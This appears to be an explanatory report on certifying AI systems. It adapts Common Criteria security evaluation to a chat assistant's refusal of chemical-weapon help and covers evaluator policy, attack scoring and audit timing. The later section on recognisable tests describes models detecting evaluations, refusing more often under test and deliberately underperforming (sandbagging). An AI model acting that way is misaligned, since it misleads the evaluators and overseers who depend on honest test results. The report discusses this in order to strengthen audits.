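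A register of approved auditors does not define a good audit, so Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on standards for an adequate audit and on whether evaluators should work inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems. The group was due to report in November 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator behind the audit laws, told the station that evaluators' contracts with the companies they evaluate can create a conflict of interest.

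At the federal level, outside audits remain voluntary. In late September 2026 President Trump presented an accord that encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Earlier that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Desai (2026), whose firm sells accredited AI assurance, claims in the Fortune opinion piece *Schellman CEO* that the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors.

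Disputes began before the new arrangements were in place. A CNBC report, republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, describes how OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was still finalising contracts with its evaluators. Nobody had settled how to fund embedded evaluators, how much access they would have or whom they would report to. Those terms largely determine whether an evaluator could work at AAL-1 or AAL-3, so the pledges cannot yet be assigned a level.

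## What carries over from security certification to AI, and what does not

Writing a Security Target for a language model is one way to test how much of Common Criteria works for AI. Some parts are easy to write, but the central claim is difficult because a model's behaviour is learned and nobody can list everything it will do.

### A Security Target for a refusal

The company, product and figures in the example Security Target below are invented. The company claims that its chat assistant refuses to help people make chemical weapons. The headings are a shortened version of those in NIAP's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2022).

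| Part | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| TOE boundary | version 3.2 of the model, its system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model), and the filters that screen requests and answers, as used on the public chat website |
| Outside the boundary | the service for programmers, web search and other tools, versions adapted for particular customers, the company's internal models |
| Threat | a person without specialist training wants instructions for making a chemical weapon |
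| Assumptions | users reach the model only through the website; the filters are on; nobody has stolen the weights; the company suspends accounts that repeatedly trigger the filters |
| Refusal claim | the assistant gives no meaningful help with making a chemical weapon, however the user words the request |
| Usefulness claim | the assistant answers ordinary chemistry questions |
| Process evidence | a written definition of "meaningful help"; records showing that a second engineer approved each change to the prompt or filters; a procedure for handling reported failures |
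| Tests | the laboratory sends 2,000 prohibited requests and 500 ordinary ones, and chemists grade the answers; four testers then spend 20 working days trying to defeat the refusal |

The usefulness claim is there because a model that refused everything would satisfy the refusal claim.

Much of this draft would work. An auditor can check who approved a change to a filter, just as they can for a change to a firewall's code. The boundary and assumptions are also clear enough for a buyer to see, for example, that the laboratory did not test the service offered to programmers. The first problem is the refusal claim.

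### Claims that nobody can list

Security requirements for ordinary software usually break down into separate items. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a Protection Profile for web browsers, whose many requirements include secure handling of cookies, deletion of browsing data and isolation of the part that displays pages. A laboratory can test each one and record a result.

Patel argues that this method does not work for machine learning because a learned component's behaviour cannot be listed, and a standard cannot specify its typical failures before people discover them. He finds it unclear what the functional requirements for a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, should be.

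The refusal claim covers every possible wording of a request, so the laboratory can only test a sample. If the assistant refuses all 2,000 prohibited requests, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the failure rate for requests like these is below about 0.15% (roughly 3/2,000). If users send 100,000 such requests a year, as many as 150 could still succeed. The estimate applies only to requests that resemble the sample, and a determined person will keep looking for a wording that works.

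The chemists may also disagree about what counts as "meaningful help", since textbooks contain a lot of relevant chemistry. The company's written definition has to set a threshold, but the company may have to keep the definition confidential, because a precise one would show readers which information matters most to a weapon maker. Buyers would then be relying on a claim without knowing how its key term was defined.

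According to ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, Common Criteria is based on the idea that the same input produces a predictable output. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, which makes the usual design and testing requirements hard to apply. If a request has a 1% chance of getting past the model's refusal, someone who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The Security Target would therefore have to state how many attempts the claim covers.

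Randomness in an AI system's output is probably an easier problem than sensitivity to wording, because evaluators can repeat a test and report a rate. Common Criteria evaluations already include a similar statistical estimate for the source of randomness behind a device's encryption keys. Repeating a test doesn't show how the system would respond to wordings that nobody has tried.

The design evidence is also insufficient. Evaluators could read the source code of the assistant's filters, as they read a firewall's at EAL4, but the assistant's refusals come mostly from the model's weights, and the company has no document explaining which weights produce a refusal.

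Mathematical proof is unlikely to fill the gap. ISO (2023) describes how to use formal methods to prove certain robustness properties of neural networks. A proof might show that slightly brightening a picture never changes how a network classifies it. But "meaningful help" has no comparable mathematical definition on which to base a proof. An ISO draft on statistical methods for assessing robustness is better suited to the refusal claim, although the results would still depend on the sample.

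### Attempts to extend Common Criteria

The people who maintain Common Criteria know about these problems. The summary of ICCC's *Panel Discussion* on AI says current evaluation methods "might not fully capture" the security of AI systems. Several groups are working on extensions, but most of this work is at an early stage.

The most direct attempt to extend Common Criteria to AI is ISO/IEC 26160, a project begun on 3 February 2026. It will add notes on AI to the existing assurance requirements and evaluators' work units. ISO/IEC says the document also considers a new class of functional requirements specifically for AI. Vendors could eventually choose requirements from that class as they now do from the catalogue for ordinary products, but the project has only a working group's draft so far.

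ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, the working group responsible for the standard, is also questioning the concept of the Target of Evaluation (TOE). Its *Liaison Statement* (2026) describes a study of products, including cloud services and AI, that may not fit the idea of an IT product installed on the customer's premises. The study could lead to a new definition of the TOE. In March 2026 the group extended the study by six months.

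Laboratories and national agencies have their own proposals. The agenda for ICCC's conference in Rome lists several talks on evaluating AI (ICCC, 2026). One was by Ilyes Azouani of the French testing company CLR Labs, whose team has written a modular Protection Profile for machine learning systems. ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026) describes a group that the French agency ANSSI set up in 2025 with French laboratories. The group has produced general methods that are based on Common Criteria and extend it in places, and it wants international approval for them. The methods are not tied to a particular use or evaluation level, so somebody would still have to write the requirements for a chat assistant.

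Even a finished profile might not cover the refusal claim. According to ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), CLR Labs evaluators apply vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing to AI-specific assets, instead of the usual focus on exploiting the model. These assets are defined in prEN 18282, a draft European cybersecurity standard. Such testing could give buyers good evidence that an intruder cannot steal or alter an assistant's model, but much weaker evidence about what the assistant tells an ordinary user.

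An academic proposal, *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (2023), divides the evidence into three factors: the data used to train and validate the model, the training process, and the model's behaviour in operation. Data should be assessed separately because it can change the result even if the process and the tests stay the same. In one of the paper's examples, repairing corrupted training samples makes a malware detector more robust. For the chat assistant, the data factor would include the examples from which the model learned to refuse, which the draft Security Target omits.

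The paper also describes an application that keeps data private without any specific protection, because it returns only the predicted label and the attack needs more detail to work. A certificate for such an application would no longer be justified if the company later showed users more of the model's output. Evaluators therefore need to examine the application as well as the model.

### Scoring the effort needed to defeat a safeguard

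The refusal claim could also be based on the attack potential scores in Common Criteria: no attack scoring below a stated number of points gets meaningful help from the assistant. A laboratory could disprove that claim but never fully confirm it, and the same is true of claims about a firewall's resistance to attack.

The existing points table would need changes. *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, from BSI (the British standards body, not the German security agency), proposes a new table for deep learning, starting with image recognition. Evaluators have to search published research for possible attacks, and the proposal counts about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 with "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow". A suitable table would let a laboratory set aside attacks that are too demanding for the level it is testing.

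BSI's proposal keeps the five factors but redefines them in terms that machine learning researchers use. Examples include whether the attacker can see inside the model, how much computing time the attack takes, how many queries it needs, and how noticeable it is. The attacks that a laboratory considers would depend on the risk:

| Risk to users | Example | Attacks to consider |
|---|---|---|
| low | personal use with no security role | those that need little or no knowledge of the model or of deep learning |
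| significant | a checkout that recognises groceries | those that researchers have demonstrated with real objects |
| high | object detection in a self-driving car | those by someone with full knowledge of the model, its training data and its defences |

The project was still a working draft in March 2026. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026) reports that the draft's editors are developing attack scenarios and will also look at threats to language models and AI agents. Testing the scores on a model product is a possible future project, so there is no evidence yet that two laboratories would give the same attack a similar score.

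Suppose defeating the chat assistant's refusal takes five weeks, expert skill, public information, easy access and an ordinary computer. In the current general table, this attack scores 7 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 14, or Moderate. As with the firewall flaw, the score would fall to 1 once the expert published a method that anyone could copy in an afternoon.

The chat company runs the website, so it can block a published method for every user at once, while a firewall vendor has to wait for customers to install a patch. The certificate should therefore give the company's response time alongside the effort score. None of this would help if the company released the weights, because people could run the model without the filters and the company could not update their copies.

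Effort scores also need updating as attackers' tools improve. If a layman can get another AI model to do the expert's work, six points for expertise is too many. A scheme would need to revise its scoring table regularly and rescore old results. Under Common Criteria, old results are rescored only when a vendor volunteers for a re-assessment.

### One model in two configurations

The model version named in the Security Target does not fully identify what the laboratory tested, because the result also depends on the harness, the software that presents tasks to the model and manages the information it works with. For example, the same model might solve 60% of a set of puzzles with one harness and 95% with another that keeps better track of what the model has already tried.

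An auditor who tests a model with only one harness could conclude that it lacks an ability that users with a better harness would find. The evaluated configuration for an AI system therefore has to specify the harness as well as the model, prompt, filters and tools.

Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when an auditor examines one part of a company and wrongly treats the result as a judgement on the whole. They describe four kinds, and the draft Security Target is vulnerable to all four.

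| Abstraction error | How it could affect the chat assistant | Similar problem in security certification |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio blindness | the laboratory tests the website, but a version made for one customer has weaker filters | a supplier certifies a controller but not the software that programs it |
| Configuration drift | the company relaxes a filter, or sends some requests to a different model at busy times | an administrator takes a firewall out of its evaluated configuration |
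| Safe components, unsafe assembly | the assistant refuses in a chat but not when other software connects it to tools | the Athena smart card leaked its key although its library had a certificate |
| Boundary mismatch in security | the website is secure, but an intruder can copy the weights from the company's servers | the Windows 2000 evaluation assumed controlled access to the computers |

A change of harness is closest to configuration drift. Brundage and colleagues point out that adding a tool or changing a filter can alter the risk even when the model stays the same. At their second assurance level, auditors would develop statistical signatures to check whether the deployed model is the one they examined. It would also help if schemes published the evaluated configuration in machine-readable form, as Patel suggests. A monitoring program could then compare it with the live service and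 report a changed prompt or filter, which a signature of the model alone might miss.

Boundary mismatch is a reason to distrust the draft's assumption that nobody has stolen the weights. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had intellectual property related to their AI research stolen. A Security Target that makes this assumption therefore leaves out a risk that has partly come true elsewhere in the industry.

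Auditing a whole company is almost the opposite of the Common Criteria approach, which limits the evaluation to something small enough to test. Both are useful for AI, because a laboratory can test a model's refusals only in a defined configuration, while a company-wide audit can reveal an internal model that nobody included in the Security Target.

### Evaluation times and the pace of releases

An AI company releases a new model about every 110 days, according to a figure that Gomez and colleagues cite. An EAL4 evaluation takes one to two years by an old estimate, long enough for at least three further releases and perhaps six. An audit at the lowest AI Assurance Level could finish before the next release, but one at the second level might not.

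Customers may keep using a model for a year or more after its successor appears, so a certificate that arrives after four months could still help them. But the newest model is often the one whose abilities are least familiar, and if releases are less than four months apart, a four-month audit that starts on release day would finish after the next release. Auditors could start before the release, but the company may still be changing the model then.

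Brundage and colleagues would review different parts of a company at different intervals. Auditors would periodically examine in depth what changes slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a further review, and automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest. In the illustration, auditors might review the approval procedure once a year, send new test requests to each release, and check the live configuration every day. This is much more practical than fully evaluating every version, but customers would have to accept that there is little evidence about a new model for its first few weeks.

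### Tests that a model can recognise

A firewall vendor can usefully prepare for an evaluation by running a Protection Profile's public tests. Preparing a language model this way can invalidate the test. If the company trains the assistant on the 2,000 prohibited requests, the assistant may learn to refuse those without getting better at refusing others. The same could happen by accident if public test questions end up in the training data.

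Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria to be protected against gaming. A scheme could publish the categories of test requests and the grading rules but keep the requests themselves secret and replace them regularly. Because outsiders could not judge the quality of the secret requests, somebody would have to check the testing laboratory's work more closely.

Secrecy does not help if the model can detect from the style of a request that it is probably a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this by giving models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asking whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then, so newer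 ones may well do better.

The study measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, not whether they behaved differently during one. But if the chat assistant refuses more often when a request looks like a test, the laboratory will overestimate how often it refuses real users. A model could also deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

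A certified firewall applies the same rules to a packet from a laboratory as to one from a customer, unless somebody has programmed it to do otherwise. A dishonest vendor could program it to detect tests, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests on its diesel cars, but an evaluator reading the source code might find this. A language model, however, can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, and there is no separate piece of code to find.

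Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary use and compare the results with samples of real conversations. At the second AI Assurance Level, auditors would also examine the model's internals to investigate sandbagging. Until these methods are more reliable, a test report should state whether the evaluators looked for signs that the model recognised the test, and what they found.

### The parts that transfer

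The practice of publishing assumptions carries over most easily. A company can write down what its claim leaves out without solving any of the technical problems above, and a customer who uses the service for programmers can then see that nobody tested that service. Some details, such as the definition of "meaningful help", may have to stay confidential. An independent reviewer could read the full version and confirm that the public summary is fair, much as METR has done with a redacted safety document.

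Grading process and product separately, as IEC 62443 does, also makes sense for AI. The chat company might have an excellent procedure for approving changes and still have a model that users can easily persuade to drop its refusal. A certificate could include a grade for how well established the procedure is, an effort score for the refusal, and an AI Assurance Level for the auditors' confidence in both. A single combined number would let a company offset a weak refusal with a well-documented procedure.

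AI auditing also needs someone to oversee the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. Common Criteria schemes have a similar power over laboratories, but critics who looked for examples of its use found none. The schemes also review every evaluation report before issuing a certificate, which is probably a better safeguard and one that an AI scheme could also copy.

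The rules for when a change invalidates a certificate should be stricter for AI than they are under Common Criteria. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For the chat assistant, new weights could end the certificate, while a changed filter could suspend it until the laboratory had retested the assistant with a new set of requests. A correction to the website's help page would have no effect. A company that adjusts its filters every week would have its certificate suspended repeatedly unless the laboratory had automated most of the retest.

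With these changes, the refusal claim would be more modest. The certificate might state that four testers with specified skills spent 20 working days on version 3.2, with a particular prompt and set of filters, and found no way to get meaningful help. This resembles a fixed-time security evaluation. A laboratory could honestly sign such a certificate, though it would not guarantee that the model refuses wordings the testers did not try.

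### Whether levels would create false confidence

A sceptic could reply that customers will never read that statement and will see only the level. According to Patel, a Common Criteria evaluation produces detailed knowledge of which requirements the laboratory tested thoroughly and which it barely touched, but the certificate reduces this to "certified". The loss could be worse for AI, because evaluators know less about what they have missed. Customers could easily take "moderate assurance" to mean that a model is moderately safe, when it describes only the auditors' confidence in their findings. A government might also put off stricter rules because the leading companies all had a level.

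Brundage and colleagues recognise part of this danger and warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They defend levels because people relying on an audit need to know how strong a conclusion it can support. Without levels, a company can call its model "independently tested" after an evaluation lasting less than a week, and the public has no standard term for how limited that evaluation was.

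That defence depends on people looking up what the level means, and the history of Windows 2000 suggests that many don't. Microsoft published the limits of its evaluation, but the label "EAL4" circulated much more widely than the Security Target. Patel does not settle whether buyers would read a more informative certificate if they had one.

The objection is therefore strong against a bare number, but it weakens if the number always appears with its claim. Buyers could at least tell which profile to look up from Shapiro's label for the Windows result, "CAPP/EAL4". An AI scheme could go further and forbid companies to advertise a level without the claim, the configuration and the date of the last test. It should also not issue the two highest AI Assurance Levels until auditors can do the work those levels require, since a company that received one early would be advertising protection against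 deception that nobody could check.
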